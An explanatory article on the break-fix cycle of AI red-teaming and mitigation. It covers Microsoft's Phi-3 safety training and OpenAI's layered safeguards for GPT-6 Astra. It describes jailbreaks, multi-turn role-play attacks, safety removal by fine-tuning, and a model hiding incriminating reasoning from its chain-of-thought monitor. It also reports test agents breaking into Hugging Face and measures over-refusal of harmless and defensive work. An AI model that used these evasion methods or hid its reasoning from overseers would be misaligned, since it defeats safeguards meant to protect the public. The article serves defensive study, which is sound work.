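# Repeated red-teaming and mitigation before the release of AI models

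## What is the break-fix cycle and where did it come from?

The break-fix cycle is a method AI developers use to make a model safer before they release it. People attack the model to find out where it misbehaves, the developer changes the model or the protections around it, and the attackers try again. It is used mainly on large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents. By the end of 2023, three developers of the most capable models, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, had each described some form of it. In 2024 Microsoft used the phrase "break-fix cycle" to describe the training of its Phi-3 models.

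Developers work this way because they cannot tell from a model's design how it will behave. A language model first learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text. The developer then trains it further on chosen examples and on people's ratings of its answers, a step called fine-tuning, so that it follows instructions and declines dangerous ones. Because nobody writes a rule for each possible request, someone has to try an unusual request to learn how the model responds.

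### The basic terms

Red-teaming, the attacking half of the cycle, means deliberately trying to make a model or its safeguards fail to find weaknesses. A chemist who tries, on a developer's behalf, to get a poison recipe out of a chatbot is red-teaming it. A mitigation is any change a developer makes to reduce a risk, such as extra training that teaches the chatbot to decline the chemist's questions. Safeguards are the full set of protections around the model. For the chatbot, they might consist of that trained refusal, a classifier (a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and can block them) and a rule that suspends accounts after repeated attempts.

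A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, such as giving the chemist the recipe. A universal jailbreak works for most or all of a class of harmful tasks, such as nearly every poison on the chemist's list. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce the forbidden behaviour, so four recipes from a hundred attempts is a rate of 4%. Over-refusal is the opposite fault, refusing harmless requests. *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) describes an early version of GPT-4 that refused to tell a user where to find cheap cigarettes.

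The attack success rate depends on who or what decides which attempts succeeded. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, gave the same answers to eight automated judges, which ranged from a list of refusal phrases to a large language model with written criteria. On 520 answers from one small Meta model, one judge counted 1.9% as successful attacks and another 7.7%. One of the researchers read the answers and counted 5.0%. Most of the extra cases in the 7.7% were refusals that the judge had flagged because they mentioned things like bombs. The team also reviewed 76 papers on red-teaming. Sixty-six reported an attack success rate, and only five had developed their own definition of harm. A rate is therefore hard to interpret without the judge's criteria, and comparing rates from two judges is risky.

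### What a model could do, and what people can get it to do

Developers run capability tests and safeguard tests. A capability test measures what a model could do without restrictions. Testers often turn the safeguards off for it, because if the model refuses a question about nerve agents, they can't tell whether it could have answered. A safeguard test checks whether anyone can get the model to do something harmful with its protections in place. The testers face the same refusals, classifiers and account limits as a member of the public, and a refusal counts as a good result.

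The reports on GPT-4 cover both safeguards and capabilities. OpenAI described an early version with minimal mitigations and the version it launched, and it often used the early one when discussing risks, to show what the model would do with few restraints. When an expert asked the early version how to make a dangerous chemical at home, it gave the steps. The launch version declined the same request. The refusal is evidence that a safeguard worked, but not that the model had lost the knowledge, and OpenAI acknowledged that jailbreaks could still bring out forbidden content. The Alignment Research Center, an outside research group, examined a question purely about capability, whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without human help, and concluded that it probably could not yet do so.

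The two kinds of result are related because weak safeguards against a particular harm matter little if the model cannot help with that harm. If it can, the safeguards are all that prevents it from helping, and the break-fix cycle is mostly an effort to find out whether they work.

### The cycle in outline

In its simplest form, the cycle starts when a developer builds a release candidate, a version of the model that may be released if it passes testing. The developer's own staff attack it first. Outsiders such as contractors, government institutes and specialists in fields like biology or fraud then attack it too, which is called external red-teaming. The developer sorts the findings by how bad each harm would be, how much effort it took to produce and whether several findings come from the same weakness. It then fixes what it can by retraining the model, adding a classifier or narrowing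 access.

After that, testers run the old attacks again to see whether they still work (a regression test) and look for new ones. Someone with authority then decides whether to release the model, repeat the cycle or hold the model back. Some developers explain the reasons for that decision in a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use.

In practice, the cycle is less orderly. OpenAI's outside experts tested versions of GPT-4 whose mitigations were still being developed. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta used red-teaming findings to improve both its safety training data and its benchmarks, the standard tests on which it scored later versions.

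### From war games to language models

Red teaming is much older than AI. In American war games of the early 1960s, red stood for the Soviet Union and blue for the United States, and a red team was a group that played the enemy. By 2003, when the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense, published *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities*, the term also covered devil's advocates and other groups that an organisation sets up to challenge its own plans. One of the longest-lived examples was a Navy programme, founded in the early 1970s, that searched for weaknesses the Soviet Union might exploit to threaten American missile submarines. The board attributed the programme's survival to steady funding, access to the details of the submarine programme, freedom to criticise, and a direct line to a senior official outside the submarine programme who could order corrections.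 It called the wider record of red teams in the Defense Department "mixed at best". Some teams lost their independence to the bureaucracy they were meant to challenge, and others were so far removed from decision-makers that nobody acted on their findings. An AI company can fail in the same ways, for example if testers find a flaw a week before launch and nobody is willing to delay the release.

Computer security took up the practice early. Karger and Schell's *Thirty Years Later* revisits one case, a 1974 US Air Force report on the vulnerabilities of Multics, a pioneering multi-user operating system. Analysts of that period searched for flaws and tried to remove them, a method that *A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws* calls "penetrate and patch". This work rarely ended, because more flaws kept appearing. In the commercial world, "tiger teams" of specialists attacked systems after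 release, and the owners patched the specific holes the teams had used. In *Testing for security during development*, McGraw (1998) wanted to replace this practice with analysis of the code while programmers were still writing it.

The phrase "build it, break it, fix it" comes from a programming contest, introduced in *Build It, Break It, Fix It* (2016), in which teams wrote software, attacked one another's submissions and then repaired their own. In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) applied the scheme to AI, using a classifier that detects offensive messages. Crowdworkers wrote messages that they considered offensive but that the classifier labeled safe. The researchers trained a new classifier on those messages, and the crowdworkers attacked again, for three rounds of 1,000 messages each. As a control, the researchers collected 3,000 offensive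 messages from people who had no classifier to beat. A classifier trained on the attacks scored 67.6 out of 100 on new attack messages, against 41.8 for one trained on the control messages. Both sets contained 3,000 messages, so the gain came from the attacking and not from extra data alone.

Anthropic applied the approach to general chatbots. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, recruited 324 American crowdworkers, who made 38,961 attempts to get an AI assistant to say harmful things. At each turn the assistant offered two replies and the worker picked the more harmful one. The researchers trained a scoring model on these choices and used it to build two safer versions of the assistant, which the crowdworkers then attacked. One version generated sixteen replies and showed only the one scored least harmful. It was the hardest to attack,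 though often because it was evasive. The researchers trained the other version to produce replies that scored as less harmful, and larger models trained this way were harder to attack.

Two of their other results have held up. Placing a set of example conversations before each chat, a simple mitigation, had looked effective on a fixed list of test prompts but made no clear difference against people who could adapt. And when reviewers reread 1,000 of the conversations, their agreement on which attacks had succeeded was only poor to fair. Wan and colleagues measured the same problem in automated judges four years later.

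Formal red teams for language models barely existed when chatbots reached the public in late 2022, according to *Summon a Demon and Bind it* (2023), an interview study of people who attacked the models. OpenAI had begun recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 in August 2022. More than 50 took part, from fields such as cybersecurity, biological risk and international security, and the company ran several rounds of testing as it added new layers of mitigation. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 responded to forbidden requests 82% less often than GPT-3.5. It also acknowledged that its experts came mostly from English-speaking Western countries and from academic or industry backgrounds, which probably shaped the risks they looked for.

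Meta measured its progress from round to round when it red-teamed *Llama 2* (2023). More than 350 people, including employees, contractors and staff from outside firms, tested each new internal version over several months. Meta counted the prompts per person per hour that drew a forbidden response, and for the smallest model this rate fell from 1.8 to 0.45. It also re-ran the prompts that had worked on the previous version, and each new candidate withstood 90% of them on average. Both figures are evidence of real improvement, but the hourly rate also depends on the attackers' skill and persistence, and on average a tenth of the known attacks still worked after each round of fixes.

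### Why fixing a model differs from patching software

The word "fix" comes from software, where a fault usually sits at an identifiable place in the code. A programmer changes those lines, and the input that used to trigger the fault no longer does. In the 2016 contest, attackers had to prove each defect with a test case, which the organisers checked against a reference program. A single repair could show that several reports concerned the same defect.

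A language model has no reference program that gives the right reply to every request, and no line of code that contains the fault. Retraining adjusts a vast number of numerical weights so that the model is more likely to refuse requests that resemble the training examples. Replies are also partly random, so an attack that fails once may succeed on the next try. Retraining therefore lowers the probability that an attack succeeds, and the developer has to run tests to estimate by how much and for which requests.

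The same adjustment can unintentionally disrupt other behaviour. The results of Dinan and colleagues are a small example. Their scores run from 0 to 100 and combine how many offensive messages the classifier catches with how many of the messages it flags are actually offensive.

| Test | Original classifier | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original test (Wikipedia comments) | 83.3 | 81.3 | 78.9 | 78.0 |
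| Attacks from round 1 | 0.0 | 71.8 | 79.0 | 78.2 |
| Attacks from round 2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 64.4 | 62.1 |
| Attacks from round 3 | 0.0 | 32.1 | 0.0 | 59.9 |

The zeros follow from the design, since workers could submit only messages that fooled both the original classifier and the latest one. Each round of training recovered most of the performance lost to the attacks just collected. But the score on the original test fell after every round, by 5.3 points in total, and in the third round the classifier lost a little of what it had gained on earlier attacks in the second.

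Chatbots show similar side effects. Meta trained six variants of Llama 2 with growing amounts of safety data and found that a steady average helpfulness score hid a rise in wrongful refusals. These stayed very rare on ordinary requests, at about 0.05%, but were much more common on a set of 210 harmless prompts that looked dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack", which is a sweet. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4's confidence in an answer closely matched its chance of being right, but the match was much worse afterwards. That fine-tuning served many purposes, so safety training may not have been the cause.

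Software patches can also introduce new flaws, as analysts found during the penetrate-and-patch years. But a programmer can usually read the changed lines and work out which other parts of the program depend on them, whereas a developer who has retrained a model must run the tests again. Suspending an account or restricting who may use a model avoids this problem because the model's weights don't change. Adding a classifier also leaves the main model unchanged, but classifiers can have the same problem, as the one whose scores slipped in the table above did.

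## How does one complete cycle work?

Microsoft's work on its Phi-3 models is a good example of a complete cycle because *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (Haider, Perez-Becker and colleagues, 2024) openly describes every stage, from the training data to an attack that still worked at the end. The example is now old, and the models are small. Phi-3-mini has 3.8 billion parameters (the numerical weights that training adjusts) and can run on a phone. Phi-3-medium, the largest of the original three, has 14 billion.

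Microsoft also let anyone download the Phi-3 models. People who run a model on their own computer can leave out any classifier, and Microsoft has no account to suspend if they misuse the model. The protection therefore had to be in the model itself, so every fix in this example is a form of retraining.

### The five stages

Haider and colleagues divide the cycle into five stages:

1. **Dataset curation.** The model team gathers examples of harmful requests and suitable answers.
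2. **Safety post-training.** The team trains the model on these examples, mixed with the ordinary ones that teach it to hold a conversation, write code or solve problems.
3. **Evaluation.** The team runs benchmarks on the resulting versions and selects release candidates.
4. **Red-teaming.** A separate group, the Microsoft AI Red Team, attacks the candidates.
5. **Vulnerability identification.** Staff use the benchmark results and the red team's findings to decide which weaknesses the next datasets should address.

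Each cycle contained a smaller loop, in which the model team trained many versions on different mixtures of data, tested them and shortlisted the best for the red team. Benchmarks run automatically, so the team could run them on every version and reserve the human attackers for the promising ones. The whole cycle ran "multiple times", though Haider and colleagues don't give the number.

### How a finding becomes training data

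Suppose a red-teamer gets a candidate to write a phishing email, a message that tricks people into giving away passwords. The model team can turn the red-teamer's request and the candidate's harmful answer into training data in two ways.

In supervised fine-tuning, the team pairs the request with a good answer, such as a refusal and an offer to explain how to recognise phishing. Training then makes the model more likely to produce that answer, word by word. This training does not use the phishing email, so the model learns only from the good answer.

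Direct preference optimisation uses the mistake as well. Each training example consists of a request, a preferred answer and a rejected answer, and training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024) states that Microsoft used unwanted outputs as the rejected answers. The phishing email that the red-teamer obtained can go directly into the dataset as a rejected answer.

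Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced the method. It compares the model in training with a frozen copy from before this stage. Write π(y) for the probability that the model gives to an answer y, and π₀(y) for the probability that the frozen copy gives to it. Each answer then has a score:

s(y) = β × log [π(y) / π₀(y)]

The score is positive if training has made the answer more likely and negative if it has made it less likely. The constant β controls how closely the model stays to the frozen copy. Training tries to minimise this loss:

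loss = −log σ(s(preferred) − s(rejected))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. At the start the model and its copy are identical, so both scores are zero, σ is 0.5 and the loss is about 0.69. Suppose training doubles the probability of the refusal and halves that of the phishing email. With β at 0.1, the gap between the scores is about 0.14 and the loss falls to about 0.63. Pairs that the model still ranks wrongly have the most influence on the next adjustment. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting the model could degenerate.

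Earlier methods needed a separate model to score answers and then reinforcement learning, which is slower and less stable. A simpler method helps a team that expects to retrain many times. However, the model still retains information about phishing and may give the harmful answer if a request is worded very differently from the training examples.

Red-team findings supplied only part of the safety data. Microsoft began with public datasets, had GPT-4 rewrite answers in them, and recast some of the material as instructions, using a method from *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023). The paper also found that a few hundred safety examples, about 3% of the training set, could make a model substantially safer, but that with too many, the model began to refuse harmless requests that looked like dangerous ones.

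The public data covered a broad range of harms, and Microsoft built its own datasets for specific risks that the red team reported. It used each dataset for supervised fine-tuning or preference optimisation, depending on which worked better. As part of the safety training for the larger Phi-3 models, Microsoft reused the datasets it had built to correct mistakes the red team found in Phi-3-mini, with slightly more examples. The larger models also went through red-teaming.

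### Choosing which version to attack

The team measured both general quality and safety for every saved version of the model, since a version could become safer by becoming less useful. In one benchmark, GPT-4 played a hostile user over several turns and also rated the harmfulness of the replies from 0 to 7. Other benchmarks tested whether the model could recognise hateful or biased text. Haider and colleagues caution that those scores reflect how well a model detects harmful content, not what it will write.

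The XSTest benchmark measured over-refusal. It has 200 unsafe prompts that a model should refuse and 250 safe ones that it should answer. The table gives the results for the final Phi-3 models and for Phi-2, an earlier Microsoft model.

| Model | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 1.5% | 0.4% |
| Phi-3-mini | 75.0% | 23.2% |
| Phi-3-small | 96.5% | 26.4% |
| Phi-3-medium | 79.0% | 12.4% |

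Phi-2 refused almost nothing. Phi-3-mini refused three quarters of the unsafe prompts, but also 58 of the 250 safe ones. XSTest is designed to expose this fault, so people would see fewer wrongful refusals in everyday use than on this test, as Meta had found with Llama 2. Still, Microsoft chose these versions after all the rounds, so the cycle had not removed over-refusal. The large difference between Phi-3-small and Phi-3-medium suggests that the team had limited control over it.

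### How the red team tested the candidates

The red team worked independently of the people who trained the model. Its harm categories came from Microsoft's internal Responsible AI Standard and did not always match those in the training data. This mismatch made the test harder, since a red team that looked only for harms the trainers had prepared for would have missed any the trainers had overlooked.

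The team imagined two kinds of adversary. A low-skilled adversary is an ordinary chatbot user who asks for harmful content directly. An intermediate adversary tries to get around the model's refusals, using methods that anyone can find online. The red team simulated each kind with single messages and with longer conversations, which gave four scenarios.

| Attacker | Single message | Conversation of several turns |
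|---|---|---|
| Low-skilled | Direct requests in English | Repeated requests, written automatically by GPT-4 |
| Intermediate | The same requests, combined with simple disguises or public jailbreaks | Attempts to lead the model towards harmful content, including some by hand |

The list stops at the intermediate level, with no scenario for an expert who spends weeks on one dangerous goal, or for someone who downloads the model and trains the refusals out of it. The second possibility is serious for a downloadable model. *Safin-1.5* (2026), a report from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, cites earlier findings that even a single fine-tuning step can weaken a model's safety training. Microsoft encouraged developers to fine-tune Phi-3 for their own purposes.

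The red team did much of its testing with PyRIT, the Python Risk Identification Toolkit, free software that grew out of scripts the team had written for individual jobs. In single-message tests, the software sends a set of prompts to the model, stores the replies and passes them to a scorer, usually another language model with instructions for that type of harm (Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues, *PyRIT*, 2024). It can also produce many variants of each prompt, which helped the team find weak spots in Phi-3 that one wording might have missed.

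For conversations, a tester gives an attacking model a goal. The attacking model writes a message, the target replies, and the scorer judges whether the reply contains the forbidden content. If it doesn't, the attacking model uses the conversation so far to write its next message. Lopez Munoz and colleagues demonstrated this on Gandalf, an online game in which players try to talk a chatbot into revealing a password. Their automated attacker obtained the passwords for the first four of ten levels.

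The Phi-3 red team spent six weeks preparing prompts and testing versions of the text models and of a related model that accepts images. It used more than a thousand prompts in 15 harm categories, including chemical and biological weapons, election information, hate speech and sexual content. Six weeks is long enough to try many known attacks on several versions, but a thousand prompts across 15 categories averages fewer than 70 per category.

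Automated scoring can distort results like these, as Wan and colleagues' comparison of judges showed, so the red team checked PyRIT's scores by hand and corrected the mistakes it found. Haider and colleagues do not report how many scores the reviewers changed or whether two people scored the same reply, so the remaining error is unknown. PyRIT is still being actively developed, and Agent Security Index's *Best AI Red Teaming Tools in 2026* (2026) lists a new version from September 2026.

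### The 75% reduction

Haider and colleagues measured the overall effect by comparing the models' responses to a set of the red team's prompts before and after several rounds of the cycle. Harmful content fell by 75% on average. For example, if 40 of 100 prompts in some category had drawn harmful responses before, a 75% reduction would leave 10. An ordinary user would see harmful responses less often than these rates suggest, because the red team wrote the prompts to provoke them.

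It is not entirely clear which models the figure covers. Haider and colleagues attribute it to the Phi-3 models in general, but Lopez Munoz and colleagues published a chart with the same caption and described it as showing the Phi-3-mini results for only seven of the 15 categories. They also say that harmful content decreased in all the categories.

A larger problem is that the test prompts came from the red team, whose findings had also shaped the training data. Haider and colleagues do not say that they held any prompts out, meaning that they kept them from the people designing the fixes. If some of the test prompts, or close variants, were also in the training data, the 75% is partly the result of a regression test. It would show that the model had learned to handle known attacks, but would be weaker evidence about new ones.

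The comparison also can't show that repetition helped. The "before" models had no safety training, so the 75% is the effect of all the safety training together. Haider and colleagues write that repeated rounds dealt with many more risks than a single round of fine-tuning typically can. This is plausible, because the later rounds addressed weaknesses that nobody knew about at the start. But they did not train a model in one large round for comparison, and they give no results for the individual rounds, so the first round may have achieved most of the reduction.

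A fair test would give two copies of the same model equal amounts of safety data. One copy would get all of it at once, and the other would get it in batches, each based on the failures that remained after the previous batch. New attackers would then attack both copies.

Anthropic had run a roughly similar experiment two years earlier in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), the source of one of the public datasets that Microsoft reused. The researchers repeatedly trained a model, had crowdworkers compare its answers, and used the comparisons to train the next one. Their first results favoured this approach, but the models trained this way had also received about 20% more data and better training settings. The researchers then ran a controlled test with two models, each trained on about 44,000 comparisons. The first model's comparisons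 used only answers from early models, while the second's were divided equally between early models and two later, improved sources. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second model's answers.

That result supports the idea that data from a model's latest version is more useful than the same amount of data from an old one. However, both models in the controlled experiment trained only on helpfulness, and the crowdworkers did not try to make them misbehave. The experiment therefore makes Microsoft's claim about repeated rounds more believable but does not test it. The Phi-3 figures do show that safety training, informed by red-teaming, made the models much less likely to give harmful responses to that red team's prompts.

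### What the cycle left unfixed

In August 2024 Microsoft announced Phi-3.5-MoE, a larger, multilingual model. The red team recruited fluent speakers to test it by hand in English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch, because there was little earlier practice to follow. The model typically refused direct requests in all four languages and withstood well-known jailbreaks. But when testers drew it into role-play over several turns, it produced sexual and violent content, fake news and hate speech in every language, including English.

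Haider and colleagues report no later round that fixed this weakness. Most of the automatic checks would have missed this kind of weakness, because each message in a long conversation can look harmless and the testers had to adapt as they went. A model can therefore do well on single messages and still fail against a patient user with no special technical skill. The red team did little testing in less widely used languages, and Haider and colleagues warn that safety training in English may not carry over as well to those languages.

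By 2025 Microsoft's red team had tested more than 100 generative AI products. It concluded that automation lets a team cover more risks but human judgement remains crucial, and that red-teaming should not be confused with running safety benchmarks. It also found that attackers don't need advanced mathematics to break a system, which fits the success of simple role-play against Phi-3.5-MoE. The team believed repeated cycles make a system harder and more expensive to attack but never completely secure.

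Microsoft kept the method for its next models. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) reports a two-week exercise in which the red team found several risky behaviours in the 14-billion-parameter model. The model team addressed them with further rounds of safety training. Attacks generated by an algorithm against Phi-3-medium did not work on Phi-4. This is mildly encouraging, although an attacker could run the algorithm on Phi-4 itself. The *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* (2025) describes an almost identical approach for a smaller model. Microsoft has since expanded its group of testers. In *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (2026), Siva Kumar, who was also on the Phi-3 red team, announced an alliance that includes universities, researchers and regional experts.

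Other researchers have automated more of the loop. In *MTSA* (2025), the attacking model trains alongside the target. *Safin-1.5*, from a Shanghai team, goes further and automates the choice of fix. In each round, its software attacks the model, tests several training recipes on a small scale and then runs the most promising ones in full. It accepts an update only if safety improves while the model still answers harmless requests and follows instructions. If several updates pass, the one with the largest safety gain becomes the new model.

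This makes explicit a trade-off that Microsoft's staff had to judge for themselves when they chose between versions. Compared with the previous Safin model, the success rate of one type of attack fell from 82% to 14%, but the rate on a test of multi-turn attacks fell only from 64.78% to 32.08%. The new model also had a different internal design, which makes some dangerous knowledge easier to remove, so the loop may not account for all of the improvement.

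## How do frontier developers run the cycle today?

Microsoft had to put every fix for its downloadable Phi-3 models into the models themselves. OpenAI and Google keep their most capable models on their own servers, and people use them through an app or an API (a connection that lets other software send requests to the model). Both companies can therefore also make fixes outside the model. A jailbreak that gets past the model's trained refusals may still fail because a classifier blocks the answer, or because the company suspends the account before the attacker learns anything useful. Red-teamers at these companies therefore attack the whole system as well as the model.

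Protections also start earlier than they used to. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, covers three successive stages: research, when the company keeps models in sealed test environments; use by its own staff; and release to the public.

### Where a developer can make a fix

Mitigation can begin as early as the training data. A developer can leave out material on a dangerous subject, such as cyberattacks, so that the model learns less about it. The model may still pick up some of the skill from ordinary programming material, which the developer can hardly leave out if people will use the model to write code.

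This kind of fix matters most for a downloadable model like Phi-3, because people can train it to stop refusing and then get at whatever it knows. Giving the model knowledge it never acquired is harder, although someone with the right material could try. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's approach. It describes removing a dangerous capability entirely as ideal, but says that nobody has yet found a reliable way to do so and that removal may damage too many useful abilities.

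Trained refusals are the next layer, and developers still produce them by retraining, as Microsoft did. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how OpenAI also taught Astra, its most capable public model when it came out in September 2026, to apply either of two boundaries in cybersecurity. The standard boundary permits much dual-use work, which could help either a defender or an attacker, while the stricter one rules out most of it. OpenAI can switch a suspicious account to the stricter boundary without retraining the model.

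Classifiers then check the conversation as it happens. Some of them read the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it produces each word. If the pattern resembles the start of a harmful answer, the system pauses the output while a second check reviews the content and either blocks the answer or lets it continue. OpenAI introduced this with the GPT-5.6 models and reserves it for higher-risk uses. A broader system scans every conversation in two steps. A fast classifier flags anything related to biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, then a slower reasoning model classifies the answer by type of threat, if any, and blocks high-risk answers.

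OpenAI trained Astra's biology refusals separately from the classifiers, so that the two would be less likely to fail on the same attacks. Suppose the model wrongly answers 10% of harmful requests and the classifiers miss 10%. If the failures are unrelated, 1% get past both, but if both fail on mostly the same requests, nearly 10% do.

A classifier that checks one conversation at a time can miss an attacker who spreads a project over several sessions in harmless-looking steps. Account-level limits address this. When an account sets off enough warnings, OpenAI reviews it automatically and sometimes by hand. The company can then monitor the account more closely, apply the stricter boundary, withdraw the most advanced biology or cyber capabilities, or ban the user. Trusted access, by contrast, gives vetted people help that the system refuses to everyone else.

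Astra's last layer is a monitor for harmful actions that no user asked for. It reads the model's chain of thought (the reasoning the model writes out before answering) and actions, and can pause or end a task. The monitor runs while the model works, so the model may do some damage before the monitor stops it. For some API requests, the monitor can only send an alert. OpenAI also found that Astra has more control over its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. The monitor may therefore have become less reliable at the same time as OpenAI extended it to the public product.

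### How fast each layer changes, and what it costs

OpenAI does not give turnaround times for these layers. The speeds in this table are inferences from what each change involves.

| Layer | What a fix requires | Speed | Cost to legitimate users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | A new training run, usually for the next model | Slowest | Lost knowledge, for defenders as well as attackers |
| Trained refusals | More training, then a repeat of the tests | Slow | Wrongful refusals for everyone |
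| Activation classifiers | New training for each model | Medium | Pauses and wrongly blocked answers |
| Text classifiers | New examples, or a changed threshold | Fairly fast | Delays and wrongly blocked answers |
| Monitoring of the model's actions | A changed threshold or rule | Fairly fast | Interrupted tasks, especially long ones |
| Account limits | A decision about one account | Fastest | Lost access for a user who may be innocent |

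A developer in a hurry will tend to choose a fix from the lower half of the table, but these fixes impose a continuing burden. Google Cloud's *Safety (Responsible AI)*, a guide for companies that build on Google's models, lists delay, expense and over-blocking among the drawbacks of filters. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead.

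Astra's biology results suggest how much over-refusal can increase when a model becomes stricter. OpenAI found that, without classifiers, Astra responded safely to 99.8% of the most severe requests, against 94.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but wrongly refused 2.2% of harmless ones, up from 1.1%. SecureBio, an outside biosecurity group, tested Astra with its safeguards on, using its own list of requests that a system should refuse. Astra refused 82.9% of these, against 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while its wrongful refusals rose from 1% to 4.7% of harmless requests. By SecureBio's standard, Astra still answered about one in six requests that it should have refused. Those answers were not all equally dangerous. SecureBio had noted in its earlier review of GPT-5.6 Sol that the risk varied substantially from one answer to another.

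Safeguards block much more legitimate work in cybersecurity. Defenders often write proof-of-concept exploits, small programs that show an attacker could use a flaw, to decide which flaws to repair first. Astra completed 2.4% of these tasks with standard safeguards and 92% under Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's programme for vetted defenders. For authorised red-teaming of computer systems, the figures were 7.4% and 76.9%. OpenAI blocks these tasks on purpose because they are also useful to attackers, but security workers without special access lose nearly all of this help. Before the launch, OpenAI warned that the safeguards would cause more friction than it ultimately intended.

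Trusted access reduces this drawback, but it makes safety depend less on the model and more on how well users are vetted. An attacker who steals a defender's account gets the defender's permissions. OpenAI lists compromised accounts among the threats it plans for, and individual members of the programme must turn on extra account security to use Daybreak Blue.

### How OpenAI prepared GPT-6 Astra

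OpenAI classifies dangerous capabilities under its Preparedness Framework, which has two thresholds, High and Critical. In February 2026 it released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, and it has strengthened its cyber safeguards with every launch since, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). For GPT-5.6, OpenAI worked mostly on the system around the model, adding activation classifiers and improving coverage of universal jailbreaks that automated red-teaming had found. For Astra, it worked on the model's own refusals again and improved the system's ability to recognise attacks that span several conversations.

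On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. A model at that level can, for example, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and write working exploits for them without human help. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards for such a model during development, even if the company does not plan to release it. OpenAI therefore paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements and tested its safeguards more heavily.

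OpenAI had recently learned that testing could itself be dangerous, when AI agents taking ExploitGym, a hacking test, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. Capability tests often run without safeguards, and OpenAI concluded from later tests that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-in. After the incident, it paused some frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's. It held back certain larger runs for future versions of Astra longer than that, and restarted the main one on 28 August.

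On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold. It wrote that it had delayed parts of the model's development and release over several weeks to strengthen and test the protections, which it now considered sufficient. It released the model two days later.

Much of the red-teaming was automated. OpenAI uses attacking models, including one called GPT-Red, to search for prompts that defeat its models. It then uses some of these attacks in training to help fix the weaknesses they expose. For tests of the finished system, OpenAI often let its red-teamers and their tools see the target's chain of thought and the internal safeguard policies, which the public can't see. This access makes weaknesses easier to find, and it partly makes up for the advantage that real attackers may have in numbers or time.

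The system card reports that regression tests of earlier jailbreaks found no material regressions. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, the earlier cyber jailbreaks no longer led to a qualifying exploit, and systematic variations on established attacks also failed. But the search for new methods found additional jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and OpenAI added mitigations for them. It was still testing those mitigations against new and adapted attacks when it published the card.

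One measured part of this effort took the equivalent of about 200,000 hours on a single Nvidia A100 GPU, or almost 23 years. The full effort was larger, because this figure covers only the computing used by the target model and not by the attackers. The amount of computing is only a rough guide to how thorough a search was, since a better attacking model can find more weaknesses with less computing.

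Four private red-teaming organisations, which OpenAI does not name, also attacked Astra. They could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked a request, and they sent successful attacks to OpenAI so that it could reproduce and fix them. OpenAI rated the severity of each jailbreak first by how much forbidden behaviour it unlocked, and then by whether the model still performed well while jailbroken, because some jailbreaks make a model's answers much worse. None of the four organisations found a jailbreak that met these criteria.

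That result is good evidence that a serious jailbreak was hard to find with the outsiders' level of access. Some may still have existed, since OpenAI's own search, with more access, had found new ones. If the outsiders attacked after OpenAI had added its last mitigations, their attempts partly tested those fixes, but OpenAI does not give the dates.

OpenAI expects more jailbreaks and has a response team on call around the clock to investigate them. It is also working with other companies on a common scale for rating jailbreaks. The cycle therefore continues after release, when the attackers include members of the public.

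### What the 91.5% leaves out

In the most prominent result of the misuse testing, Astra refused 91.5% of requests on OpenAI's cyber jailbreak evaluations (95% confidence interval 88.4–94.4%), compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol (53.9–64.1%). The intervals are far apart, so chance does not explain the difference. Their width suggests that the test used a few hundred prompts.

OpenAI ran this test on the model alone, without its classifiers or other production safeguards. The full system would presumably have blocked some of the requests that Astra answered, so in this respect the 91.5% figure understates the protection of the public product.

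The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol, on the other hand, probably overstates Astra's advantage. Models instructed to jailbreak earlier GPT models wrote the prompts, so the older models were bound to do badly. On one set of high-risk biology prompts, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% and Astra 97.3%, but this doesn't mean that GPT-5.6 Sol answers 94% of dangerous biology questions in ordinary use. The zeros in Dinan and colleagues' table arose in the same way.

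OpenAI sensibly took half of the prompts from an attacking model whose output had played no part in Astra's training, so that half works as a held-out test. However, the published figure combines the two halves. Astra's refusal rate on the held-out half would be 83% if all the failures were there and 91.5% if they were evenly divided. Either would be a large improvement on 59%, but a separate figure would better show how Astra handles unfamiliar attacks.

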